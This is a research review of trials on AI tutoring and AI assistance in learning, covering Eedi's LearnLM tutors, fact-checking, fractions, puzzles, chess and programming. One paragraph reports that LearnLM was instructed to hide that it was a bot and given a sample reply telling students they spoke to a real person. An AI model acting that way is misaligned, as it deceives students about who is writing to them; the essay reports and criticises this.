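Tutored students clearly did better on the retry than students given hints, but a tutor had just discussed that question with them. The misconception measure is also easy to pass, since a student who guessed every time would pass two times in three. Neither measure showed a clear difference between LearnLM and human tutors. The gaps were 1.8 points (−1.7 to 5.4) for correcting the mistake and 0.4 points (−2.5 to 3.3) for resolving the misconception.

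Performance on the next topic is the better test of learning, because students faced a new problem before getting any help with it. Those who had just had a LearnLM chat did 5.5 points better than those who had talked to a human tutor alone (interval −1.4 to 12.4). McKee and colleagues put the probability that LearnLM had any advantage, however small, at 93.6 per cent. LearnLM's lead over hints was clearer, at 10.1 points (4.6 to 15.4), while the human tutors' was 4.6 points (−0.7 to 9.7).

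The comparison with hints is flawed because students could cancel a chat before the first message arrived, and the researchers then counted them as having received a hint. If students who cancelled were less willing to work, this would have lowered the hint scores and made tutoring look better. The flaw should matter less for comparing LearnLM with human tutors, because students cancelled before they knew which kind of tutor they had.

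The next-topic comparison includes only students who reached the next unit on the same day, which happened after 70 per cent of LearnLM chats and 75 per cent of human ones. Some of the missing cases had no next unit because they came at the end of a sequence. But if LearnLM chats took longer and slower students ran out of time, the remaining LearnLM students would have been stronger, and the result would overstate LearnLM's advantage. The trial could also understate that advantage, because several tutors said they had picked up new ways of questioning from LearnLM and may have used them when working alone.

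### Checking the messages

LearnLM drafted 3,617 messages. Tutors sent 74.4 per cent unchanged, or 76.4 per cent if we include drafts in which they altered only one or two characters, usually to remove an emoji. They changed 926 drafts in all, and the median change affected 59 characters. Sessions had about eight messages each, so tutors changed roughly two per session.

Pacing was the most common reason for changes, at 44.3 per cent. LearnLM often prompted students to explain an answer they had already got right, and tutors intervened when students became frustrated. Another 33.6 per cent of changes clarified facts or context, and 19.5 per cent adjusted the tone.

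After the trial, tutors reviewed the changed drafts for safety and accuracy. They found five errors and no harmful content. In one error, LearnLM wrote that a student had chosen "certain" when the student had chosen "impossible". In another, it inserted Chinese characters into an English sentence.

Google's *Our latest commitments in AI and learning* gives the error rate as 0.1 per cent of all messages. The tutors found the five errors among the 926 drafts they changed, but the review did not cover the 2,691 they approved. It would therefore have missed any error a tutor overlooked during a lesson, so the true rate could be higher than 0.1 per cent, but not lower.

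The absence of harmful content is more convincing, since a teacher would probably notice a harmful message and change it. But finding none in 3,617 messages is consistent with a true rate of up to about 1 in 1,200. The chats were also short, and each concerned a single mathematics question. The students were doing schoolwork with a teacher reading every reply, not red-teaming the model, so the audit doesn't show how LearnLM would respond to someone seeking dangerous material outside ordinary classroom use.

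The audit also didn't check whether messages were honest about who was writing them. LearnLM was instructed not to let students know it was a bot, and its instructions included a sample reply reminding rude students that they were speaking to a real person. That claim was at least partly true because a teacher approved each message, but it would be a lie if the AI tutored without supervision. The researchers had told students that tutors might use AI.

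### What the supervision hides

*Research Notes*, from Stanford University's SCALE education research programme, concludes from the trial that AI can be a reliable teaching tool "on its own". The trial cannot show this, because a qualified teacher always supervised LearnLM and the results reflect the work of both.

The approval rate also doesn't show how many messages would have been acceptable without supervision. LearnLM wrote each draft in a conversation that the teacher had already corrected where necessary. Without those corrections, one bad message could have led to others, and some frustrated students might have given up. Teachers may also have replaced some good questions, so supervision could have made LearnLM's tutoring worse. Researchers would need to send some of LearnLM's drafts straight to students to measure the effect of supervision.

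Checking every message also limits the savings. In a small simulation with tutors playing the students, McKee and colleagues estimated that a tutor could handle 41 sessions an hour with LearnLM, compared with 35 without it. The cost per session fell from about £1.00 to £0.86, and nearly all of that was still the tutor's pay.

In Eedi's press release about the trial, its chief executive, Ben Caulfield, called the research the "first definitive proof" that AI can safely match one-to-one teaching. Eedi's *Launched*, which later announced a follow-up trial, more accurately calls the same findings "signposts, not conclusions".

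### A larger trial with a broader test

For the follow-up, Eedi and Google DeepMind kept each student with one kind of help throughout. The plan, *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics* (Brazão, 2026), describes four groups. One got Eedi's standard explanations and practice, one got human tutors, and two got supervised AI tutors, one of which also had information about the student's past work. The follow-up also added an outside test as its main outcome: Star Maths, a standardised test that adjusts its difficulty to the student.

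*5 things you should know about new AI tutor study* (2026), from the American education news site The 74, reports the results for 1,179 students at ten schools who used Eedi for one lesson a week over ten weeks. After a mistake, students with any kind of tutor got similar follow-up questions right 56 to 58 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent after standard help. Human and AI tutors did about equally well, and giving the AI more information about the student made little difference.

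None of this carried over to Star Maths. Among the 916 students who took the test before and after, those with AI tutors scored about the same as those with standard help, and those with human tutors scored slightly lower. Tutored girls tended to do slightly better than girls without tutoring, while tutored boys did worse. The researchers call these differences tentative.

In 2025, students with LearnLM led by 66.2 to 60.7 per cent on the next topic. The new figures show a near-tie between AI and human tutors, but they appear to be for a second question on the same topic. Brazão's plan lists the two as separate outcomes, so the new figures neither confirm nor contradict LearnLM's earlier lead, although The 74 presents the near-tie as a change from 2025.

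The Star Maths result also does not rule out a small benefit. The students spent only five or six hours on Eedi, and the comparison group spent that time practising too. According to the plan, even with the full sample, the trial would have had only a 59 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between the two AI groups. Kraft found a median effect of that size in education trials.

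In September 2026, Eedi began a trial of a less supervised tutor with more than 15,000 students. The AI writes to students directly, and humans step in only if a conversation goes wrong. J-PAL's *Bridging the Gap* describes a separate trial of Eedi with about 5,900 students during the 2026–27 school year, again using standardised Star tests.

Google has also tested Guided Learning, a mode of its Gemini chatbot that grew out of the LearnLM work, with 1,763 students in Sierra Leone. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026) reports that after eight weeks their mathematics scores were 0.258 standard deviations above the control group's. Students who started with stronger skills gained most. Teachers planned and led the lessons, so the gain comes from the chatbot and the lessons together.

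### Near and far transfer

Researchers call transfer "near" when a new task closely resembles the practised one and "far" when it differs greatly. Trattner applies this distinction to fact-checking and adds a middle level. For someone who has practised checking claims about vaccine trials, judging a claim about another vaccine trial would be near transfer. Judging a vaccine claim that rests on a misleading photograph would be intermediate, because the subject is the same but the kind of evidence differs. Using the same checking strategy on a political quotation would be far transfer.

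The next-topic problems in the 2025 Eedi trial tested fairly near transfer. The material was new but built directly on the previous unit, and students met it the same day. Star Maths differed more from the tutored material and came later, and no benefit of tutoring appeared on it. Neither trial tested far transfer, such as using the mathematics in a science lesson.

### Does checking claims with AI teach people to check claims?

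Trattner uses the term "epistemic transfer" for the effect of AI-assisted fact-checking on how well people later judge new claims without AI. The proposed trial extends the basic design to four randomly assigned groups. One sees the AI's verdict first. Another sees the evidence and must judge the claim before the verdict appears. A third checks claims without AI, and a fourth does an unrelated task. One to two weeks later, everyone judges new claims without AI.

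The protocol uses two measures. The epistemic transfer effect is a learning effect on new claims after the delay, measured against either group without AI. The tool-removal cost is augmentation straight after practice, that is, accuracy with the AI minus accuracy without it. Despite its name, it does not measure lost skill.

Trattner uses "verification on loan" for one possible pattern, in which the AI improves people's judgements while they have it, but later they do no better or worse than the comparison group. To show this, researchers must decide in advance what range of differences is small enough to count as none, and the whole confidence interval must fall within that range. Failing to find a significant difference isn't enough.

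Existing studies answer only parts of the question. Trattner cites DeVerna and colleagues (2024), who found that imperfect fact-checks from a language model could make people worse at telling true headlines from false ones while they were using them. In that case, removing the tool would improve their performance. Liao and Sundar (2026) found that interfaces with a way to verify answers reduced trust in a misleading chatbot, but they did not test people's later judgement.

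Rani and colleagues (2026) followed people who discussed claims with an AI over four weeks. The AI made them more accurate during each session, but their accuracy before getting help did not detectably improve from one session to the next. Their accuracy on new items just after using the AI fell over the weeks. The study had no comparison group that never used AI, so it cannot show that the AI caused the fall.

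Trattner also describes a trial with 552 American adults, of whom 474 returned after a median of eight days to judge 16 new claims. They had practised on ten claims by seeing the AI's verdict first, seeing the evidence first, or checking sources without AI. Immediately after practice, the verdict-first group judged 88.6 per cent of claims correctly with the AI and 69.2 per cent without it, while the evidence-first group judged 92.1 and 64.3 per cent correctly. But everyone in these two groups judged the AI-assisted claims first, so tiredness could explain part of the drop.

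At the later test, people who had seen the evidence first did no better than those who had seen the verdict first. The estimate slightly favoured seeing the verdict first (odds ratio 0.79, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.62 to 1.00), but the trial could not establish that the two methods were equally good. It also had no group that skipped the practice, so it does not show whether either method taught people anything. The AI's verdicts were always correct, so people got no practice at catching its mistakes.

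## Fractions, logic puzzles and chess: effort, persistence and underlying ability

A low score on a test without AI can mean that people couldn't solve the problems or that they didn't try hard. The trials in schools and universities mostly recorded scores, so they provide little evidence of which it was. Experiments with fractions, logic puzzles and chess add measures of effort, such as how many problems people skip, how long they think before asking for help and how much they practise.

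### Fractions and reading

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 paid participants. In the first, 354 people worked through twelve fraction problems, starting with 3/5 + 1/4 and progressing to multi-step calculations. One group could use a GPT-5 chatbot that had already been given each problem, while the control group worked alone. Everyone then did three more problems without help. The second experiment repeated this with 667 people and a modified design. The third, with 201 people, used reading questions modelled on the SAT, an American university entrance test.

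| Final three problems, no help for anyone | Solved, after AI | Solved, controls | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Experiment 2, fractions | 71% | 77% | no significant difference | |
| Experiment 3, reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The 17-point gap in Experiment 1 is probably an overestimate. The researchers excluded 43 of the 163 controls (26 per cent) from the analysis, but only 6 of the 191 people with AI (3 per cent). There was no pretest, and one would expect this imbalance if people had to do reasonably well on the practice problems to stay in, because someone who was bad at fractions could meet that standard with the chatbot's help but not without it.

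To illustrate how much this could matter, suppose, with invented numbers, that 26 per cent of the AI group were also weak at fractions, that weak people solve 20 per cent of the final problems and everyone else solves 74 per cent, and that using AI harms nobody. The AI group would average about 61 per cent, because most of its weak members stayed in the analysis. The controls would average 74 per cent, because their weak members were excluded. The exclusions alone would produce a gap of 13 points.

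In Experiment 2, everyone took a pretest of three fraction problems without help before learning which group they were in, so the researchers could compare the groups' starting ability on equal terms. The controls also got a side panel of worked examples, which was removed before the final problems so that both groups lost some help. The gap in problems solved shrank to 6 points. It was about the same, 78 against 85 per cent, among the roughly 140 people in each group who had solved every pretest problem. In that subgroup, people who had used AI skipped 7 per cent of the final problems and controls skipped 5 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

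The instructions may explain some of the remaining difference. Only the controls were urged to use pen and paper and take their time, while the AI group was told to feel free to ask for hints, answers or solutions. People who have just been working carefully on paper may well keep doing so in the test.

The 6-point gap also does not show that anyone lost a skill. The controls had just done eleven fraction problems by themselves, and the first test problem, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, was one of those eleven. The second test problem contained the same sum. Controls who had worked out a few minutes earlier that 2/3 + 1/4 is 11/12 had a head start over people who had asked the chatbot for the answer. The gap is a learning effect on problems the same as or very close to the practice ones, most likely because the AI group missed some practice.

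Missed practice is a less convincing explanation for the reading result, because five practice questions, each about a new pair of short texts, seem too few to teach adults much about reading. Yet people who had used AI scored 0.42 standard deviations lower on the final three questions (95 per cent confidence interval 0.11 to 0.73). Exclusions were more even between the groups here, at 19 of 104 people with AI and 14 of 97 controls, and a gap of 11 points remained after Liu and colleagues removed the two lowest scorers from the AI group. A drop in effort seems more likely than a drop in reading ability. But the instructions had again urged only the controls to take their time, which matters a good deal in a close-reading task.

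### What a skipped problem measures

Liu and colleagues measured persistence by the skip rate. Wrong answers carried no penalty, so they reason that anyone who skipped a problem chose not to engage with it. In the reading experiment, they also counted any answer given in under five seconds as a skip, since nobody could have read the texts that quickly.

However, they scored skipped problems as wrong, so the share of problems solved depends on both ability and willingness to try them. In Experiment 1, people who had used AI attempted 80 per cent of the final problems and got 71 per cent of those right. Controls attempted 89 per cent and got 83 per cent right. The gap is 12 percentage points on attempted problems, compared with 17 on all problems. *Persistence Study Results*, the page of a community project that reuses the experiment's materials, reports skips and accuracy separately for this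 reason, though its organiser calls the project a demonstration and not a serious replication. Accuracy on attempted problems is also biased, because people tend to skip problems they find hard, which inflates the accuracy of whichever group skips more.

Glessmer (2026), in *Reading more AI stuff*, questions whether skipping problems is good evidence about persistence. Participants earned about $3 regardless of how long they took or how well they did, and they were not there to learn fractions, so it made sense to finish quickly. She writes that she would not have felt motivated either if a chatbot she had been encouraged to use had suddenly vanished after a dozen problems.

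The flat payment can't by itself explain the difference between the groups, because the controls were paid the same way. The instructions had also warned the AI group that the chatbot would be unavailable for some problems, though not when. But Glessmer is right that the setting limits what we can infer from a skipped question. Someone who gives up on a fraction to save a minute of badly paid work might persist for an hour with a problem that matters to them. The counts are also small. In the reading experiment, skip rates of 8 and 1 per cent amount to about 20 skipped questions in one group and two or three in the other.

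Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why AI might reduce persistence. People may get used to solving problems in seconds, so that working unaided feels slower and harder than before, or they may never find out what they can do alone. The experiments measured neither. Live Science's *10 minutes is all it takes* reports that the study has now passed peer review, and its headline says AI can "erode your motivation" in that time. But the largest of the three experiments, which also had the best controls on fractions, found lower scores and no clear difference in how often people skipped problems. The evidence for a loss of persistence is therefore weaker than the evidence for lower scores. Either effect could also have worn off within the hour, since all the tests came immediately after the chatbot was removed.

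### People who asked for answers

In Experiment 2, participants also reported how they had used the chatbot. Those who mainly asked for answers solved 65 per cent of the final problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76 per cent, about the same as the controls. Because participants chose how to use the chatbot, this comparison doesn't establish that asking for answers lowered scores or that asking for hints is safe.

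Participants were randomly assigned to have the chatbot or not, but those who had it chose what to ask. For example, 100 people with AI might include 50 who are in a hurry and 50 who are patient. Whatever they did beforehand, the hurried people would solve 60 per cent of the final problems and the patient people 80 per cent. If the hurried people ask for answers and the patient people ask for hints, those who ask for hints will score 20 percentage points higher, even though the chatbot affected nobody's score.

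Liu and colleagues reply in part that people who asked for answers also did worse on the final problems than on their own pretest, which takes some account of where they started. But the pretest had three one-step problems, while two of the three final problems had several steps, so some drop was to be expected. A fractions pretest also does not measure how much of a hurry someone is in. The researchers caution that the pattern may not be causal.

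Other studies have found similar patterns and have the same weakness. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) had people play endgames in Connect Four and Othello with a chatbot's help, then play similar ones without it. The researchers gave the chatbot the best next move each time, so the quality of its advice hardly varied. People who explained their own thinking to the chatbot tended to do better later (a correlation of +0.36, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one), and people who asked directly for solutions tended to do worse (−0.22). The Othello experiment also included a group with no AI. The chatbot raised scores while people had it, but afterwards the two groups differed by only about a quarter of a disc on a 64-square board, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

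*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports a randomised experiment in which people who relied heavily on AI submitted good answers whether or not they spent much time on the task. On a follow-up, those who had spent little time did substantially worse than those who had worked at it steadily. But people who put in more time may have been more conscientious with or without AI.

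Researchers would have to control the kind of help people get to find out whether asking for answers causes the lower scores. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026), a study of students learning to write mathematical proofs, proposes a trial that would do this. One group would have a chatbot that gives answers, another would have a chatbot that gives only hints, and a third would receive feedback on the proofs they submit. The model and course content would stay the same as far as possible, and everyone would later work without AI.

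### Logic puzzles with a price on help

Researchers can change how tempting it is to ask for help instead of controlling what help people get. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) did this by charging for help. Each puzzle gave six objects and five rules that together fixed the objects' order. Participants had two attempts, and after the first they learned how many objects were in the right place but not which ones. Some objects carried marks linked to particular positions, so people could get faster by noticing the pattern.

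Everyone solved puzzles alone for about eight minutes, then spent 20 minutes on a middle phase, then worked alone again. In the middle phase, one group had no help. The other two could press a button for a hint, which revealed the correct position of one randomly chosen object. A solved puzzle earned one point, worth 15 cents, and each hint cost 0.1 points (1.5 cents) in one group and 0.18 points (2.7 cents) in the other. The "AI" was a simulation that was always right, so bad advice could not explain differences between the groups.

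The analysis covered 124 people, all with university degrees. Wu and colleagues measured their speed and accuracy together as the number of correctly placed objects per minute.

| Group | Average requests for help | Gain from first to last phase (correct objects per minute) | Time per puzzle in last phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | none | +1.95 | 92 seconds |
| Expensive help | 3.33 | +1.66 | 87 seconds |
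| Cheap help | 6.67 | +1.32 | 112 seconds |

The results are consistent with easy help hindering learning, but most of the differences are weak. Wu and colleagues report a significant difference in requests and a smaller gain in the easy-help group than in the group without AI. Both results are significant only on a lenient test, which is one-sided with a 10 per cent false-positive rate, and neither would pass the usual test. Accuracy in the last phase was the same in all three groups. The clearest difference was that people who had had easy help took 20 to 25 seconds longer per puzzle once it was gone.

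Wu and colleagues excluded eight people whose account of their AI use did not match the logs. Only people in the two groups with AI could fail that check, which slightly weakens the comparison.

#### Why assisted scores predict too much

Wu and colleagues also predicted each person's speed in the last phase from their speed in the middle phase. People who had used the AI were slower than predicted by an average of 0.22 correct objects per minute, while those who had not were faster than predicted by 0.15.

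Suppose Dana and Eli each place four objects correctly per minute in the middle phase. Dana places all four herself, while Eli places three and the button supplies the fourth. Once the button is gone, Dana still places four and Eli places three. Anyone who knew only their middle-phase scores would have to predict the same result for both. The best single guess, 3.5, would be half an object too high for Eli and half an object too low for Dana.

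Eli has not become worse at puzzles in this example. Assisted scores will overestimate later unassisted scores whenever the help raises scores, even if it does no harm to learning. The overestimate therefore isn't evidence that the AI reduced anyone's ability.

#### A model of underlying ability

Raw scores from a few minutes of puzzles are noisy, because one person may get lucky on an early puzzle and another may be accurate but slow. Wu and colleagues therefore built a Bayesian model to estimate how much each person had learned. The model starts with a rough assumption about each person's ability, revises it using the data, and produces a range of plausible values instead of a single number.

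The model begins with *starting ability*, which is assumed to follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Ability can't be seen directly, but it should raise accuracy and shorten response times, so the model represents a person's accuracy in the first phase as their ability plus random noise, and the logarithm of their response time as noise minus their ability. Someone who is quick and accurate gets a high estimate, and someone who is accurate but slow gets a middling one.

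The model estimates *later ability* from the last phase, using the same link between ability, accuracy and time, so both estimates are on the same scale. The difference between them is the person's *individual change*, which can be negative. The model does not use scores from the middle phase, so help from the AI can't inflate anyone's estimated ability.

Finally, the model relates the change to two things. One is starting ability, since beginners may have more room to improve. The other is *solo share*, the fraction of time on each puzzle that a person spent working before first asking for help, averaged over the middle phase. People who never asked have a solo share of 100 per cent. The estimated relationship, with solo share measured in standard deviations from the average, is:

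expected change = 0.668 − 0.531 × starting ability + 0.125 × solo share

Four invented people show what this means.

| Person | Starting ability | Solo share | Expected change | Expected later ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0 | average | +0.67 | 0.67 |
| Ben | 0 | 1 SD below average | +0.54 | 0.54 |
| Carla | −1 | average | +1.20 | 0.20 |
| Dev | +1 | average | +0.14 | 1.14 |

Carla starts two units behind Dev and ends less than one unit behind him. Ana and Ben start at the same level, and Ana gains slightly more because she works alone for longer before asking. That difference is small compared with what each of them gains, and real people would also vary around these expected values.

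The link with solo share is also uncertain. Its 95 per cent credible interval runs from 0.002 to 0.246, and it widened to include zero when Wu and colleagues added the price of help to the model. The number of requests showed no link with learning (0.0004, interval −0.122 to 0.124). Wu and colleagues conclude that how much people think for themselves matters more than how often they ask for help. The model with solo share was only modestly better than the model with requests at predicting the results of people left out of the fitting.

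Nobody assigned people a solo share, so faster learning could lead to a higher solo share rather than result from it. A person who is picking up the puzzles quickly needs the button less and will work alone for longer. Adjusting for starting ability does not remove this problem, since two people who start level may learn at different speeds. Solo share also ignores everything after the first request, so someone who takes one hint after ten seconds and then thinks hard for another 90 has a solo share of only 10 per cent on that puzzle. Wu and colleagues describe the link as an association, which is all the evidence supports.

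### Chess with help on demand

The fraction and puzzle experiments each lasted an hour or less. Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani, who worked on the Turkish trial, joined Stefanos Poulidis of the business school INSEAD to study chess players over 12 weeks. According to Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*, the participants were 216 members of chess clubs who had trained for at least a year, about half of them aged 18 or under. They could earn up to $150 in bonuses on top of a $10 payment. They had good reasons to improve, unlike people doing fractions for a flat fee.

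In the project described on the page *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, players practised against a chess program set to their level. At critical moments, they saw an alert that the position contained a best move, but the alert did not reveal it. After they moved, the platform either confirmed that they had found it or showed them what they had missed and why it mattered. Players were randomly assigned to two groups. One had only the alerts, while the other could also press a button at any time to see the best move, the idea behind it and a suggested continuation.

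After 12 weeks, players with only the alerts had improved by 64 per cent and players with the button by 30 per cent, Poulidis reports in INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*. The players with the button had done better during training, as the Turkish students had with their chatbot. The difference in learning persisted in tests weeks after training ended, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning*. This trial therefore also provides evidence on retention, which the fraction and puzzle experiments do not.

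Both groups had AI help and both improved, so the trial compares help on demand with help at set moments. It does not show that AI help is worse than none. Glessmer notes that players who had never used the platform learned less than either group, but those players were not randomly assigned and had not received the extra training or the payments.

#### Less practice as well as less effort

Players with the button completed 24 per cent fewer training games. This drop is a more convincing sign of reduced persistence than a skipped fraction problem, because it built up over three months in people who had chosen to train. In surveys, many said that pressing the button made a game feel like less of an accomplishment.

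It also means that the difference in learning has at least two possible sources, since these players practised less and got less out of each game. As a rough estimate, if improvement were proportional to the number of games, playing 24 per cent fewer would cut a gain of 64 per cent to about 49 per cent. Fewer games would then account for 15 of the 34 percentage points between the groups, and what happened during the games would account for the other 19. Improvement is probably not exactly proportional to practice, and if later games taught less than early ones, as they often do, the missed games would account for less of the difference.

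The researchers found that the losses came from requests for help during the games in positions that were difficult but within the player's reach. Requests in very easy or very hard positions made little difference. This fits the idea that players learn most by struggling with problems they can just about solve. But players chose when to ask for help, so this finding is less secure than the overall comparison between the groups.

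#### Knowing the risk and pressing anyway

Players with the button asked for help about five times per game in the first week and 11 times by the twelfth. Many of them understood well how the help affected their learning, whereas the Turkish students had misjudged the chatbot's effect on theirs. One player told the researchers that using the button would not win games against humans later. When asked what they would want in future training, 40 per cent of the players with the button chose no tips at all, the most popular answer. Glessmer reads this as a wish to have the temptation removed.

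Stronger players were no better protected than weaker ones. Motivated players lost less, but they still learned less with the button than without it. INSEAD Knowledge defines motivation as the hours per week that players said they had spent on chess before the study. This is a rough measure, since a keen player may have little free time.

Knowledge at Wharton suggests making players wait 30 seconds for a hint or limiting the number of requests per session. The chess trial tested neither of these, only removing the button completely. The puzzle experiment comes closer, since a higher price also discourages requests. People who paid more asked about half as often and were faster once the help was gone. But each group had only around 40 people and accuracy did not differ, so the result justifies a larger trial but not yet a redesigned tutor.

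## Programmers learning a new library: the skills needed to check AI's work

Chess players who could ask for the best move did better in training but learned less. Programmers face a similar temptation, because a chatbot can write code for a library they have never used. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested how this affects learning, partly because of a concern about safety. As AI writes more code, programmers increasingly supervise it, so they have to notice when the code is wrong and work out why. Programmers have usually learned to do this by writing code and fixing their own mistakes. If AI takes over that work, new programmers may never learn to check its code.

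The trial tested whether programmers learn less about an unfamiliar tool when they use AI to work with it, which is one step in this argument.

### Two tasks in 35 minutes

The 52 participants used Python at least once a week and had more than a year's experience with it, but had never used Trio, a Python library (a package of ready-made code). Anthropic, the AI company that supported the research, describes them as mostly junior, although 29 had been coding for at least seven years. Each earned a flat $150.

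Trio is for asynchronous programming, in which a program does other jobs while one waits, for instance, for a reply from a website. The first task was to write a timer that printed every passing second while other functions ran. The second was to retrieve records and handle any that were missing. Participants had up to 35 minutes for both tasks, with written explanations, examples and web search. Half of them, chosen at random, also had a chatbot running GPT-4o, which could see their code and write the full solution if asked. The researchers told everyone to work as fast as possible, then gave them a quiz without AI.

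### Building the quiz

Shen and Tamkin started with four types of question common in computing courses: debugging (finding what is wrong with a piece of code), code reading (explaining what it does), conceptual (understanding the principles behind it), and code writing. They left out code writing because people would have lost points for small syntax errors that a web search or an AI can easily fix. The quiz therefore concentrates on skills that seem useful for oversight, but it doesn't measure whether the AI users were worse at writing Trio code.

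One debugging question showed a program that opened a "nursery" incorrectly. A nursery is a block of Trio code that starts several jobs and waits for them all to finish. A simpler, invented question of the same type might show a timer that should print a number, pause for a second and repeat, but instead prints all its numbers at once. The code is missing the word "await" before the instruction to pause, and without it Trio doesn't pause. Someone who had made this mistake while writing a timer would probably spot it quickly, but someone who had pasted in a correct timer might never have seen the mistake before.

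The researchers refined the quiz through user testing and four pilots. They checked that each question had a suitable average score and that people who did well overall tended to get it right. In the third pilot, screen recordings showed people scrolling between questions to find clues, so the researchers spread the questions over several pages. The final quiz had 14 questions worth 27 points and covered seven concepts from the two tasks.

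In the first pilot, 35 per cent of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25 per cent still did in the second, despite stricter warnings. The researchers then moved to another recruitment platform, where they could check screen recordings. Trials that don't monitor their comparison group, such as Barcaui's, may have had the same problem without detecting it.

### The gap in scores

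According to Anthropic, the AI group averaged 50 per cent on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67 per cent. Shen and Tamkin report a difference of 0.738 standard deviations (P = 0.010). With only 26 people in each group, that implies a 95 per cent confidence interval from roughly 0.2 to 1.3, so the loss could be modest or very large.

The size of the gap in points is less clear. Shen and Tamkin report a difference of 4.15 points out of 27 and call this 17 per cent, but that is 15.4 per cent. Anthropic's averages of 50 and 67 differ by 17 percentage points, but its chart shows the second average at about 65, which fits the 4.15 points better. The gap is therefore probably about 15 percentage points. Anthropic also writes that the AI group scored "17% lower", which sounds like a relative loss, as in the Turkish trial, but a fall from 65 to 50 is a relative loss of about 23 per cent.

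The AI group finished in about 23 minutes on average and the group without AI in about 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance (P = 0.391). This may understate the chatbot's help, because everyone with AI finished the second task, while four people without it ran out of time. In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, Goedecke points out that the saving was also small because many participants retyped the chatbot's code instead of pasting it. He calculates that the other AI users were 25 per cent faster than the group without AI. But participants chose whether to retype, so leaving out those who did makes the comparison less fair. Retyping didn't noticeably improve quiz scores.

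The gap was largest on debugging questions and smallest on code reading, although the researchers had not planned this comparison. People without AI ran into more errors while coding (a median of three, compared with one for people with AI), and more of their errors involved Trio. Shen and Tamkin think these people learned to debug by resolving the errors on their own. This is plausible, but the trial did not vary how many errors people met.

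None of the participants had used Trio before, so the trial does not show that they lost skills, although the paper also calls the result an "erosion" of skills.

### Six ways of using the chatbot

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the 26 AI users into six patterns.

| Pattern | What people did | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation, then comprehension | Had the AI write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
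| Hybrid code and explanation | Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Conceptual inquiry | Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| AI delegation | Had the AI write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Progressive reliance | Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Iterative debugging | Repeatedly asked the AI to fix or check code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

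The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 69 per cent, slightly more than the group without AI, and the 12 in the bottom three averaged about 33 per cent. These averages alone are not enough to conclude that AI does no harm as long as people ask for explanations.

The groups are too small for that. Individual scores in this trial had a standard deviation of about 21 percentage points, so the average of two people would typically be off by about 15 points by chance, and the average of four by about 10. The researchers also devised the patterns after the trial, when they were looking for differences.

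A larger trial of the same kind would still have the fractions experiment's problem, which is that people chose how to use the chatbot. Someone who already understands asynchronous programming, for instance, can ask a precise question about Trio and will also find the quiz easier.

Two invented scenarios, both consistent with the results, show that the pattern scores can't settle whether asking for explanations protected anyone from harm. Because people were assigned at random, the group without AI should include about as many of each kind of person as the group with AI, and it averaged about 65 per cent. Suppose the people who ask for explanations would have scored 69 per cent without AI, and the others 61. Then the chatbot did the first kind no harm and lowered the second kind's scores by 28 points. Suppose instead that they would have scored 85 and 45 per cent. Then the chatbot lowered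 the first kind's scores by 16 points and the second kind's by 12, and asking for explanations protected nobody.

### Objections to the trial

The blog post *Reviewing "How AI Impacts Skill Formation"* argues that the two groups' conditions were too different to compare. Participants worked in a browser-based editor that seems to have lacked code completion, the feature that finishes a line as a programmer types. The chatbot could make up for this, so the post says the study compared having tools with having none. It also says the time limit put more stress on the participants without AI.

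Both problems could explain why people without AI might work slowly or do badly, but those people scored higher, so the objection casts more doubt on the size of the effect than on its direction. In a normal editor, people without AI might have run into fewer errors and perhaps learned less from them. Time pressure may also have encouraged AI users to skip the explanations. One wrote afterwards that they "got lazy" and read the introduction to Trio less closely than they otherwise would have.

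The quiz came immediately after the tasks, so it did not measure retention. Bergh, Vassar and colleagues (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, provide some evidence on retention from 55 computer science students who worked on three short problems in C. Students with ChatGPT scored 89 per cent on their submitted code, and those with ordinary web search scored 69 per cent. On questions about the work, the ChatGPT group scored lower than the web search group both straight afterwards (41 against 53 per cent) and two days later (39 against 52 per cent). However, both tests used the same ten questions, and the students knew that a follow-up was coming.

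Goedecke raises a different objection, that people who work faster may learn more overall because they complete more tasks. If a programmer learns 75 per cent as much from each task with AI, completing a third more tasks would make up the difference. The trial can't test this, since everyone did the same two tasks. Over months at a job, whether the extra tasks made up the difference would depend on how different they were, and on whether people learned anything from tasks they had fully delegated to AI.

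### From chatbots to coding agents

Many programmers now use coding agents, which edit files, run programs and correct their own mistakes with little user involvement. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning further, because people can delegate more. Nobody appears to have repeated the Trio experiment with an agent, but *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) reports a related experiment.

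Researchers randomly assigned 54 computer science students to build a web version of a game like tic-tac-toe with either an agent that edited the code directly or a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples for students to adapt. Students with the agent produced more accurate websites in less time, but scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on questions about their own code. Everyone then had to add features using only the chatbot. The agent group started this task with better code but did not do clearly better on it.

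The result suggests that writing code helps people understand it, even when they have some AI help. The study does not compare using agents with working without AI, and it measures understanding of only one program, whereas the Trio quiz covered ideas that apply to any program using the library.

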